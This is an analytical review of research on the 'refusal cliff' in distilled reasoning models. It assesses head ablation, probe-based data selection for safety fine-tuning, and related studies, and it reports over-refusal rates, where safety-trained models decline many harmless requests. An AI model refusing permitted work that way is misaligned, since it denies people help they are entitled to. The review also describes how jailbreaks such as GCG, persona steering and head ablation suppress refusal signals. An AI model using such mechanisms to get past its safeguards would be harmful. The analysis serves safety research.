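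In the real models, a small fraction of heads had strongly negative scores. These Refusal Suppression Heads were scattered across the deeper layers.

### What the score leaves out

The formula measures a head's contribution at the cliff, not how much that contribution has changed since the plateau. Head C would score −2.0 even if it had written the same vector at every token of the trace, which would lower the whole curve without causing any of the drop. To find the heads that cause the drop, one would subtract each head's plateau score from its cliff score, then do the same for harmless requests.

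The score also covers only the direct route from a head to the last layer. Every later layer also reads the residual stream and may respond to what the head wrote. Suppose head B's vector has no direct effect on the probe but causes an MLP in layer 24 to write something that lowers the logit by 2. Removing head B would then raise the logit by 2, even though its score is neutral.

The score is least reliable for early heads because they have the most layers through which to act indirectly. A head in the last layer can act indirectly only through the MLP that follows it. Heads in deep layers would therefore tend to score highest even if earlier heads mattered just as much. The ranking also depends on the probe, so any failure of the probe to separate harm from refusal affects the ranking too.

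### Switching the heads off

For the ablation, Yin and colleagues multiplied a head's output, the product of its attention weights $A$ and the values $V$ it reads, by a scaling factor $\gamma$:

$$O = \gamma A V$$

A factor $\gamma$ of 1 leaves the head unchanged, a factor above 1 amplifies it, and a factor of 0 removes it. The team set $\gamma$ to 0 for the chosen heads. They also rescaled the output to keep its magnitude stable, so that the model would keep writing normal text.

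Rescaling could itself increase refusal. If it was applied to a layer's combined output, and removing a head shortened that output from 10 to 8, rescaling would multiply the remaining heads' outputs by 1.25. A head that had added 1.2 to the refusal logit would then add 1.5, so some of the gain in refusal would come from amplifying heads that raise the refusal logit.

The team removed 3 and 10 percent of the attention heads to measure the refusal score, but only 1 and 3 percent when the models wrote full answers, because removing many heads can ruin the text. With 10 percent removed, the refusal score at the last template token more than doubled on JailbreakBench requests. With 3 percent removed, the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 10 percent.

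Without ablation, R1-7B and R1-8B had ASRs of 19 to 38 percent on JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak, so getting them all below 10 percent would eliminate about half to three quarters of the harmful answers.

The fall in ASR is much better evidence than the rise in the refusal score. The team chose these heads because they lower the probe's total, so removing them should raise that total almost automatically. In the invented example, the rise from 0.15 to 0.69 can be calculated from the table without running a model.

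Doubling may also be a modest gain. A score that only just doubled from 0.15 would reach 0.30, which recovers about a fifth of the drop from a plateau of 0.92, so even the heavier ablation might leave most of the cliff in place.

### How many heads are involved

It is unclear from the paper whether the percentages refer to all the heads in a model or only to those already identified as suppressing refusal. In the abstract, the figure is 3 percent of "these heads", meaning the suppressing ones, but the description of the experiment uses the percentages as criteria for deciding which heads count as suppressing. The numbers below assume that the percentages refer to all heads.

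| Model | Layers × heads | All heads | 1% | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 28 × 28 | 784 | 8 | 24 | 78 |
| R1-8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 10 | 31 | 102 |

This reading is probably right, because if a model had 50 suppressing heads, 10 percent of them would be only five, which is hardly enough to make the text collapse. So the "small set" is probably 24 to 31 heads, about as many as a whole layer contains. That is a small share of the heads in a model with a thousand, but a much larger intervention than removing one or two.

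### The missing controls

Yin and colleagues don't report ablating randomly chosen heads for comparison. Removing any 31 heads could impair a model, and their metric wouldn't distinguish an impaired model from a safe one because it counts every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal. A reply that degenerated into repetition would lower the attack success rate as much as a real refusal would. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single attention head or layer that was necessary for refusal, and broader ablation produced garbled text in response to both harmful and harmless requests.

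A suitable control would remove the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. If ASR then stayed near its original level, the choice of heads would matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied three chat models trained to refuse both harmful and unanswerable questions. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to a direction specific to unanswerable questions, and this weakened the signal along that direction substantially more than removing random heads did. That rules out general damage as the explanation, but the experiment measured only the signal, not how often the models refused.

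The cliff paper also doesn't report how removing the heads affects over-refusal or general ability. It uses two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, to test fine-tuned models but not ablated ones.

Over-refusal is particularly important here because the probe learned to contrast apologies with ordinary answers. A head that helps start an ordinary answer would therefore get a negative score whatever the request. Removing two dozen such heads might make the model refuse to give a cake recipe. In that case, "answering heads" would be a better name for them, and removing them would lower the ASR but make the model less useful.

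It is also unclear when the heads were off. The formula scales a head's output at every position, not only in the template. If the heads were off while the model was writing its trace, the trace may have changed, and the model may have refused because it had reasoned differently. In that case the experiment would provide little evidence about the last few tokens.

A cleaner experiment would start from traces the intact model wrote before giving harmful answers. Researchers would keep each trace fixed, switch off the heads only at the template tokens, and use a judge model to count refusals in the final answers. They would repeat this with random heads and with harmless requests. If switching off the chosen heads restored refusal after harmful requests and had little other effect, that would be strong evidence that those heads cause the drop.

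### Superposition and self-repair

The team warns that ablation has drawbacks. One comes from superposition, where a single vector combines many directions used for different tasks. A head that lowers refusal at the closing tag may also carry information that the model needs for mathematics or grammar, and switching it off removes both. This is a good reason to run the missing tests of general ability.

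They also mention self-repair. When researchers remove one component, later components often change their output and partly make up for the loss. In the invented example, suppose head D contributes −2.1 instead of −0.6 when head C is removed. The removal would then raise the logit only from −1.7 to −0.7, and the refusal score would reach 0.33 instead of 0.69.

Self-repair makes ablation understate a component's role, so a head may matter even if removing it changes nothing. Self-repair can't explain why the attack success rate fell. It also limits how well ablation would work as a safety measure, which is one reason the team turned to fine-tuning.

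The team examined attention heads and acknowledges that it left MLPs largely unstudied. This is a serious gap in a claim about what causes the drop, because studies of other models have found that MLPs contribute substantially to refusal.

### Heads that promote an answer

Some heads may reduce refusal because they promote something else. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model refused many of these when asked them as open questions, but almost never refused when the team listed four options and asked for a single letter.

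To find the heads responsible for the answer letter, they measured how much each head added directly to the logits of A, B, C and D. This closely resembles the tracing score, but uses answer letters instead of a probe. They then removed the top ten heads and measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", which opened 99.5 percent of the model's refusals but only 1.7 percent of its other answers.

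On questions that the model mostly refused in open form, the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. Some of the rise is automatic, because other tokens must gain the probability that the correct letter loses. But if they had gained it in proportion to their original probabilities, "I" would have reached only about 0.01, so the shift toward refusal was considerably larger than this effect explains.

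The effect is still small. About 95 percent of the probability remained on responses other than a refusal, and in Qwen3-8B refusal didn't return at all. In a separate test on Llama, adding the instruction to reply with a letter cut the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05. The ten heads seem to account for only a small part of that drop.

These heads compete with refusal by promoting an answer, and nothing suggests that they respond to refusal itself. The thinking-end template also prompts the model to answer, so some of the heads that Yin and colleagues found could work the same way. An over-refusal test would help show whether they do, because heads that only promote answers should also promote them after harmless requests.

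### How attention and MLPs divide the work

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared what attention layers and MLPs contribute to refusal in 18 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They measured how strongly the vector at a given point in the residual stream favoured refusal words over compliance words. The change in this measure across an attention layer or MLP shows how much that component adds to the refusal signal.

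In the instruction-tuned models, MLPs near the end of the network produced most of the refusal specific to harmful requests. Attention contributed more to separating harmful requests from harmless ones, especially in the early layers.

The team then tested how attention outputs and MLP outputs are linked. They copied attention outputs from a harmful request into a matched harmless one, just before the answer, which pushed the model towards refusing. Then they restored the original MLP outputs in later layers. This removed 64 percent of the push in Llama-3.1-8B and 82 percent in Gemma4-12B, but only 19 percent in Qwen3.5-9B.

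Restoring a random set of later MLPs in Llama still removed 49 percent of the effect, so the exact choice of MLPs was not crucial. The type of component did matter, since restoring later attention outputs in a further test on three models removed at most 19 percent of the effect and made it larger in two of them.

Much of attention's effect on refusal therefore passes through later MLPs, at least in some models. The tracing score misses this indirect effect, so some heads it ranks as neutral may matter a lot. Some of the suppression may also happen in MLPs that the ablation left in place.

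Attention also lowered refusal in models that refuse well. For each kind of component, Weng and colleagues divided the contributions against refusal by those in favour, counting only the difference between harmful and harmless requests. After instruction tuning, the ratio was 0.32 for MLPs and 1.20 for attention. Attention contributions that lower refusal may therefore be ordinary, and finding them in R1-8B doesn't explain why that model is less safe than others. Explaining that would require comparing its head scores with those of RealSafe-R1-8B, its safer relative.

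Weng and colleagues also tracked six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models through their reasoning. The MLPs contributed little to refusal at the quarter, half and three-quarter points of the trace, but their contribution jumped to a median of 16.8 logits just before the answer. Attention's contribution showed no comparable rise.

This suggests that refusal could also fail at the closing tag without anything suppressing it. Late MLPs may normally have to turn recognition of harm into a refusal at the template, and in some models they may not do it. But the measure tests for refusal words, which a model doesn't need to prepare in the middle of a trace, so a low reading there doesn't show that the plateau is an illusion. The six models also don't include R1-7B or R1-8B. Repeating the measurement on those two would show whether their MLPs write a refusal that attention then cancels, or never write one.

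The same study gives some reason to doubt that attention just before the answer has much effect on whether a reasoning model refuses. With reasoning off, copying attention outputs from harmful requests into harmless ones raised refusals from 14 to 58 out of 100 in Gemma4-12B, and from 11 to 39 in Qwen3-8B. With reasoning on, refusals rose only from 8 to 9 in Gemma4-12B and from 7 to 9 in Qwen3-8B. Copying in the other direction, from harmless requests into harmful ones, didn't make either model comply more often.

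After a full trace, then, changing attention at one position hardly affected what these models wrote. The heads that Yin and colleagues removed may lie in deeper layers than the ones changed here, and their models are less safe to begin with, so both results can be right. But one would also expect this pattern if their ablation worked mainly because it also turned the heads off during the trace.

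### Suppression varies with training and architecture

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) provide the best independent evidence that a single head can work against refusal, in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests: imitating safe answers, imitating reasoning that leads to a safety decision, and preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour a good answer over a bad one. They then swapped the activations of individual components between harmful and harmless prompts. This measures a component's effect on the output, including its effect through later layers, without relying on a probe.

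In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model of R1-8B, one late attention head worked against refusal after all three kinds of training. Its effect was −0.33 after plain imitation, −0.20 after training on reasoning and −0.15 after preference optimisation. The attack success rate on StrongREJECT also fell, from 34.3 to 6.7 to 1.2 percent, and the team suggest that the head's weaker effect may partly explain this improvement.

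Over-refusal rates make that explanation less convincing. The version with the strongest suppressing head refused 59.6 percent of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 42.8 and 34.4 percent for the other two. If the head suppressed refusal in general, that version should have refused the fewest. The head could still suppress refusal only after harmful requests, but a comparison of three versions of one model can't establish that.

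In Llama, training on reasoning also moved much of the influence over refusal from attention heads to MLPs, and one late MLP had an effect of +0.90. In Gemma-2-9B, after the same training, every tested head had an effect between −0.09 and +0.08, while an MLP in layer 39 had an effect of −0.44. That MLP is the strongest suppressor Nguyen and colleagues report for the model, and searching only the attention heads would have missed it.

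## What safety training on the examples with the largest drop shows

Yin and colleagues think R1-7B and R1-8B lose their refusal only at the end of the trace. If so, a few hundred well-chosen training examples should be enough to repair them. The team tested this with a method they call Cliff-as-a-Judge, which is more practical than switching off attention heads because it doesn't require changes to the software that runs the model.

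### How Cliff-as-a-Judge chooses examples

The method ranks candidate requests by their misalignment score, which is the drop in refusal score from the plateau to the end of the reasoning. A request that falls from 0.9 to 0.1 has a misalignment score of 0.8. The team keeps the highest-scoring requests that fit within a set budget. Four invented requests illustrate which requests this method favours.

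| Request | Plateau | Final | Misalignment score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | harmful answer |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | refusal |
| C | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | harmful answer |
| D | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | harmful answer |

With a budget of two, the method keeps A and D. A judge model that reads only the answers would flag A, C and D. So the method differs from an ordinary search for failures mainly in that it leaves out requests like C, which the model answers without a strong refusal signal at any point. If such requests are rare, as Yin and colleagues' account implies, the ranking mostly reflects how low the final score is.

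The team picked 700 of 40,000 candidate examples, both direct and adversarial, from the WildJailbreak training set. They fine-tuned all the models' weights in one pass over these examples, with four examples per update. This took 175 updates, while a pass over all 40,000 would take 10,000.

The probe is far smaller than a judge model, but the misalignment score requires a reasoning trace from the target model for every candidate. Generating the 40,000 traces probably took a lot of computing time, and the paper's claimed saving is in training time only.

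### Results for the two distilled models

The team compared the 700 examples with the full set and with two other ways of finding unsafe cases, keyword matching and Llama Guard.

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench ASR, R1-8B | JailbreakBench ASR, R1-7B | WildJailbreak ASR, R1-8B | WildJailbreak ASR, R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
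| Keyword matching | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Cliff-as-a-Judge | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the examples Cliff-as-a-Judge selected removed most of the harmful answers, using an eighth as many examples as Llama Guard selected. However, the resulting model has the highest ASR of the four trained versions in three of the four columns. On JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests, it differs from the model trained on the full set by only two or three harmful answers.

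The models kept most of their general ability. On MMLU-Pro, R1-8B fell from 42.7 to 41.7 percent and R1-7B from 45.4 to 44.7. Training on the full set lowered the scores further, to 40.7 and 42.9. On ARC-Challenge, R1-8B rose from 40.7 to 41.4 percent and R1-7B fell from 41.8 to 41.2. But 175 updates should change a model less than 10,000 updates would, however the examples were chosen.

The paper's abstract gives the amount of data used as 1.7 percent of the full set, but its introduction gives 1.3 percent. The abstract's figure fits the results, since 700 out of 40,000 examples is 1.75 percent, whereas 1.3 percent would be about 520 examples. The introduction also gives the resulting ASR as below 5 percent, but only one of the four figures above is that low.

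### The missing random sample

Yin and colleagues didn't train a model on 700 randomly chosen examples. The other sets in their comparison are all at least eight times larger, so the comparison can't show whether the ranking helped or any small set would have been enough. If 700 random examples had also brought ASR down to 6 percent, the results would still suggest that these models need little training, but they wouldn't be evidence for the cliff.

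Other work on the same models suggests that a small random sample could give most of the safety improvement. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu et al., 2025) trained R1-7B on *SafeChain*'s training set, 40,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces and answers. Average safety across four benchmarks rose from 45.4 to 70.6 percent with all of the data, and to 67.1 percent with 1,000 random examples, so a fortieth of the data gave 86 percent of the improvement. However, even with all of the data, the model was still unsafe nearly a third of the time, and the improvement from a better training set might not level off so early.

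STAR-1 contains 1,000 examples chosen without reference to a refusal cliff. The team started with about 41,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each one, given a relevant safety policy. GPT-4o graded the results, and the team kept only those with full marks on every criterion, then reduced that set while preserving variety.

After training on this set, the share of unsafe answers on JailbreakBench fell from 58 to 1 percent in R1-8B and from 63 to 2 percent in R1-7B. On WildJailbreak, it fell from 46.8 to 7.2 percent in R1-8B and from 50.0 to 12.4 percent in R1-7B. Yang, Yu and colleagues also trained both models on STAR-1 and report attack success rates of 0.3 and 0.2 percent on the StrongREJECT requests.

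These figures aren't directly comparable with Yin and colleagues', because the baselines and benchmarks differ. Yin and colleagues also took their training examples from WildJailbreak, which probably improved their results on the WildJailbreak test. But STAR-1 shows that a small training set can make these two models much safer without using a misalignment score to choose the examples.

Selection can still matter. When Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples with middling grades instead, R1-7B's average safety was 83.9 percent rather than 93.3 percent. Those grades measured the quality of the traces and answers, not how R1-7B had responded to the requests.

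The content of the traces seems to matter even more. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim et al., 2025) sampled 900 harmful requests at random from *SafeChain*'s data, added 100 harmless ones, and replaced the traces. Each new trace restates the problem and then states whether the request is harmful. If it is, the trace ends there. Training on these examples reduced R1-8B's average rate of compliance with harmful requests across three benchmarks from 79.4 percent to 9.8 percent. Training on 1,000 examples with *SafeChain*'s original traces reduced it only to 72.2 percent.

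In and colleagues conclude that the models have safety knowledge which their reasoning fails to activate. That also explains why a little training is enough, without assuming that refusal is suppressed at the closing tag. Yin and colleagues don't describe the traces or answers they trained their models to produce, so it is hard to tell how much of their result came from the choice of requests.

### Whether training repairs the last few tokens

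Running the probe on the retrained models would show whether the refusal score now stays high through the template, but Yin and colleagues report no such results. Fine-tuning changes every layer at every position, so the models might refuse because the drop is gone, or because they now reason towards a refusal from their first sentence.

Wang and colleagues removed the traces from STAR-1 and trained on the answers alone. If the fault lay only between the trace and the answer, this should work nearly as well as training on the complete examples.

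It nearly did in R1-8B, with average safety of 89.5 percent against 94.6. The gap was larger in R1-7B, at 79.2 percent against 93.3. But a model trained on examples without reasoning may stop reasoning, and R1-8B refuses almost every StrongREJECT request when its trace is empty. The good result for R1-8B may therefore have little to do with the closing tag.

Some evidence suggests that training also changes the start of the trace. Ri and colleagues applied STAR-1 and SafeKey, a method that builds on it, to four other reasoning models. After training, a probe at the first token of reasoning predicted the outcome less well, with AUROC down by 0.11 on average.

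### The cost in refused harmless requests

Yin and colleagues don't report over-refusal. Their two ability benchmarks wouldn't reveal much of it, because school science and general-knowledge questions rarely look dangerous.

The selection method may even encourage it. Harmless requests have low refusal scores throughout, so their scores can't fall far, and few would reach the top 700. The models would then train almost entirely on requests they should refuse.

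In and colleagues tested a training set like that. Before training, R1-7B and R1-8B each answered 99.6 percent of harmless XSTest requests. After training on only harmful examples, they answered 22.4 and 25.2 percent. Adding the 100 harmless examples raised these figures to 69.6 and 88.0 percent, but it also raised R1-7B's average compliance with harmful requests from 4.1 to 17.1 percent.

In an extreme case, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B on ten examples sampled from STAR-1, as reported in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. The share of safe answers on JailbreakBench rose from 28 to 98 percent, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 100 to 30.2 percent.

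Ten examples are far too few to teach a model what is harmful, so Xie and colleagues infer that training activates knowledge the model already has. But a model that refuses 70 percent of harmless requests has mostly learned to refuse requests in general. A low ASR after brief training is therefore weak evidence that the model already had an intact but suppressed ability to refuse only harmful requests. Showing that would require the trained model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

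STAR-1 is the best-documented case, because two teams measured both errors on several models. The last column averages the two error rates. This average is crude, but a model can't improve it just by refusing every kind of request more often.

| Model | Team | ASR | Over-refusal | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | Yang, Yu and colleagues | 37.3% → 0.3% | 5.2% → 25.2% | 21% → 13% |
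| R1-7B | Yang, Yu and colleagues | 49.2% → 0.2% | 13.2% → 41.6% | 31% → 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yang, Yu and colleagues | 5.8% → 0.0% | 1.6% → 44.8% | 4% → 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ri and colleagues | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% | 46% → 43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Ri and colleagues | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% | 36% → 43% |

Yang, Yu and colleagues used StrongREJECT and XSTest. Ri and colleagues used much harder requests, both harmful and harmless, and found that safety training mostly lowered either ASR or over-refusal while raising the other. Of the six training methods they evaluated, RAPO cut ASR in Olmo-3-7B-Think from 70.6 to 17.7 percent but raised over-refusal from 21.2 to 49.9 percent. R1-ACT raised over-refusal in all four models and ASR in three. The STAR-1 results may understate how well that dataset can work, because larger batches left each model with only 8 to 20 weight updates, compared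 with about 40 in the original recipe.

R1-7B and R1-8B, the two models that Yin and colleagues retrained, did better than the other models. They gave many harmful answers before training, and on these fairly direct requests they became better at telling harmful from harmless. Training on the 700 examples may well have had a similar effect, but without an over-refusal figure we can't tell how much of the fall in ASR was a real gain.

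A proper test of the ranking would need both measures and a random comparison group. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran such a test with a different ranking on two Llama chat models in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 adversarial WildJailbreak requests and kept the requests that sometimes, but not always, produced a harmful answer. They trained each model either on the half that produced harmful answers most often or on a random half.

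With no harmless examples in the training data, training on the hardest half of the requests or a random half made little difference. In the 8-billion-parameter model, ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5 percent to 2.1 with the hardest half and 3.1 with the random half. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 20.1 percent to 1.1 and 0.9. A random half shares about half its requests with the hardest half, which makes any difference smaller, and with ASR already around 3 percent or lower, there was little room for further improvement. All four trained models refused between 74 and 94 percent of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks.

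The ranking did make a difference when Gupta and colleagues mixed in an equal number of harmless examples. In the larger model, ASR was 5.1 percent after training on the hardest half and 7.9 percent after training on the random half. But training on the hardest half also made the model refuse more of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, 49.0 percent compared with 30.0 percent for the random half. The smaller model showed the same pattern. If Cliff-as-a-Judge's selection did lower ASR more than 700 random examples, it might also have made the model refuse more harmless requests.

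## Whether the drop is general or specific to some models

Yin and colleagues describe the refusal cliff as a common failure of poorly aligned reasoning models, though they retrained only R1-7B and R1-8B. They found little or no cliff in Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did well on safety benchmarks, and they note that the refusal scores of such models may even rise as the reasoning ends.

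Something about the safer models may prevent the drop. But the drop could also come before harmful answers in every model, and the safer models may have given too few harmful answers for it to show up in an average.

### The models with and without a cliff

The table groups the ten models by the training route Yin and colleagues assign to them. They tabulate attack success rates (ASR) only for R1-7B and R1-8B, and in their text they name only some of the models when describing the cliff.

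| Model | Training route | Added safety training | ASR, JailbreakBench / WildJailbreak | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | Distillation | None documented | 31.2% / 38.0% | Yes |
| R1-8B | Distillation | None documented | 32.0% / 19.0% | Yes |
| R1-14B | Distillation | None documented | Not tabulated | Not named |
| RealSafe-R1-7B, RealSafe-R1-8B | Distillation | Yes | Not tabulated | Not named |
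| Phi-4-Reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Not described | Not tabulated | Little or none |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Reinforcement learning | Not described | Not tabulated | Little or none |
| QwQ, Skywork-OR1, Hermes4 | Reinforcement learning | Not described | Not tabulated | Not named |

All five distilled models descend from DeepSeek-R1, so they are closer to one case with variations than to five separate ones.

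### Training route and safety training

In the table, distillation without safety training seems to produce the cliff and reinforcement learning seems to avoid it, but Ri and colleagues, unlike the table, say that Phi-4-Reasoning was trained only by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. They say that only its successor, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, went through reinforcement learning. R1-7B and R1-8B also learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning. If Ri and colleagues are right, a model can learn to reason this way and still have little or no cliff, so the R1 models' lack of safety training would have to explain most of the difference.

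The choice of base model probably matters less. DeepSeek built R1-8B on a Llama model and R1-7B on a Qwen model, and both have a cliff even though refusal seems to work differently in the two families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that by layer 16 of the chat model Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content from the vectors no longer consistently lowered refusal. Qwen2.5-7B still responded to such changes at the layer where the study read its decision.

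Stronger safety training could prevent the cliff by teaching a model to act on the harm it has recognised, or by making it refuse anything that looks alarming. The second effect may partly explain Phi-4-Reasoning's high final scores. In Ri and colleagues' tests, Phi-4-Reasoning refused 45.8 percent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a collection designed to provoke needless refusals, compared with 6.4 percent for Qwen3-8B.

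The RealSafe models are the cleanest comparison for R1-7B and R1-8B. Comparing their final scores would be more useful than comparing their plateaus, especially on requests that both a RealSafe model and its R1 counterpart answered.

### How much depends on the requests

Whether a model counts as well aligned depends heavily on what researchers ask it. Ri and colleagues tested four models on easy and hard sets of harmful requests and counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance.

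| Model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.9% | 29.8% | 85.7% | 91.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 3.4% | 15.1% | 68.0% | 88.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 3.7% | 11.9% | 47.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.1% | 7.6% | 23.0% | 44.9% |

On the two hardest collections combined, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9 percent of requests and Phi-4-Reasoning with 47.3 percent. Both would look safe on AdvBench alone. (Yin and colleagues don't give the size of their Qwen3-Thinking model, so it may not be the 8-billion-parameter one.)

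Yang, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran Qwen3-8B alongside the two distilled models. On AdvBench, the attack success rate was 35.0 percent for R1-8B and 1.2 percent for Qwen3-8B, a gap of 34 points. On the adversarial requests of WildJailbreak, the rates were 50.8 and 39.8 percent, a gap of only 11 points. R1-7B had about the same rate on both, 50.3 percent on AdvBench and 52.7 percent on WildJailbreak. The distilled models therefore stand out mainly because they fail on blunt requests, which most other reasoning models refuse.

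### The confound between model and outcome

A model that refuses nearly every harmful request will have a high average final score whatever happens inside it when it does answer.

Suppose every model works in exactly the same way. The refusal score is 0.92 on the plateau, ends at 0.95 before a refusal and ends at 0.15 before a harmful answer. If a model answers a share $p$ of the requests, its average final score is

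$$0.95(1-p) + 0.15p = 0.95 - 0.8p$$

The table combines these invented scores with measured compliance rates. The rates for R1-7B come from Yin and colleagues, and those for the other two models come from Ri and colleagues.

| Model and requests | Share answered | Average final score | Fall from plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning, AdvBench | 3.7% | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | 11.9% | 0.85 | 0.07 |
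| R1-7B, JailbreakBench | 31.2% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, WildJailbreak | 47.6% | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 85.7% | 0.26 | 0.66 |

Phi-4-Reasoning has no cliff on AdvBench, but its cliff on WildJailbreak is larger than R1-7B's on JailbreakBench. When the cliff is measured as an average over a benchmark, safety training would appear to remove it just by making harmful answers rare. In Yang, Yu and colleagues' tests, R1-7B and R1-8B answered no AdvBench requests after training on STAR-1, so an average over AdvBench could no longer reveal a drop before harmful answers.

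The arithmetic also gives a rough check on the published curves. R1-7B refused 68.8 percent of the JailbreakBench requests. If the score stays at 0.95 before those refusals, the average can't end below about 0.65, even if the score falls to zero for every answered request. If a curve ends well below that, either the score also falls before refusals or the curve comes from requests the model answered more often. A fall before refusals would weaken the link between the cliff and harmful answers. Yin and colleagues don't say which requests their averaged curves cover.

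### The test that would separate the explanations

Researchers could remove the confound by looking only at harmful requests that Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3 answered. Because of how Yin and colleagues trained the probe, the final score before each of these answers should be low, so researchers would need to examine how high the score is earlier in the reasoning and where it starts to fall.

The refusal score in cases where the safer models answer harmful requests would help show whether the cliff is general. If the score stays about as high during the reasoning as it does for refused requests, then drops sharply in the thinking-end template, the cliff is a general feature of harmful answers, and the safer models give fewer of them. If the score is low throughout, or falls gradually during the reasoning, these models fail in some other way, and the cliff is specific to models like R1-7B.

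The choice of requests could spoil this test too. Many WildJailbreak requests come with an innocent cover story, and Yang, Yu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work early, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful. A low plateau on such requests wouldn't show how the model handles direct ones. The StrongREJECT requests are more direct. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with 30.1 percent of them and Phi-4-Reasoning with 11.1 percent, which would give about 94 and 35 examples from the 313 requests. A stricter judge would leave fewer examples. Yang, Yu and colleagues counted only answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe, and they report 5.8 percent for Qwen3-8B.

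Nobody appears to have published this test, or any replication of the refusal cliff, successful or failed. Ri and colleagues discuss Yin and colleagues' finding and describe their own work as complementing it, but they didn't rerun the probe. The evidence for the cliff therefore still comes from one team. Repeating the work should be fairly easy, since the models and requests are public and the probe needs only 256 examples.

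In a related result, the vectors of refused and answered requests draw apart again near the end of the trace in both R1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, which are on opposite sides of the split. Ri and colleagues also found this U-shaped curve in Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-9B and a newer DeepSeek distillation, so it doesn't depend on the training route. The curve would be expected if answered requests lose their refusal signal in all these models, but it would look the same if their vectors stayed where they were and those of refused requests moved. Ri and colleagues also exclude the closing tag from the trace, so the two groups begin to separate before the template where Yin and colleagues locate the drop.

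*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* comes closer to testing this in GPT-OSS-20B, a model with strong safety training. When the experimenter started the trace with an analysis excusing the request, the model answered 6 of 10 requests that it had consistently refused. As the analysis became more forceful, the vectors moved further from refusal, both at the inserted text and at a later decision token. But shifts along random directions were equally large in about one draw in five, so the movement may have little to do with refusal.

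### Lost refusal signals in other kinds of model

The cliff may be one form of a more common failure if models without reasoning traces also show refusal signals that then fail to produce a refusal. Three studies from 2026 report similar failures, though none describes quite the same one.

The closest match to the shape of the drop comes from chat models. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct two questions that differed in one word, how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied vectors from the bomb question into the cake question, at one token position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused the cake question.

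Copying worked well at the word "bomb" and best at the next token, in the middle layers. It became less effective over the following tokens, then partly recovered at the last position. An average over 40 pairs of requests showed the same early peak and later weakening.

This resembles a plateau followed by a drop, but it happens over a few tokens of the prompt, and the model still refuses the bomb question. A refusal signal can therefore weaken towards the end of a text without the model complying.

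The resemblance is closer under GCG, a jailbreak that appends an optimised string of characters to a request. Hu and colleagues found that the early pattern often survived when GCG suppressed the refusal signal at the last position, and a detector based on the early pattern caught more than 85 percent of these attacks. Some of that survival is guaranteed, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the added string can't change the vectors before it. Likewise, the closing tag can't change the plateau. An intact early signal is therefore good evidence that the model detected something harmful, but it doesn't show that the model was still inclined to refuse.

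Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, suppressed refusal deliberately. They found a direction that separates prompts for a compliant persona from prompts for the opposite persona, and added it to the vectors of two chat models at layer 20. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the refusal rate on StrongREJECT requests fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent, although more than half of the new replies were incoherent. Removing the persona direction at the same layer brought the rate back to 96.8 percent.

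That recovery is weaker evidence than the result two layers later, because removing a direction immediately after adding it mostly undoes the addition. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 restored refusals to 85.9 percent, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6 percent. So the model could still produce refusals once the interference was gone, much as Yin and colleagues report after switching off attention heads.

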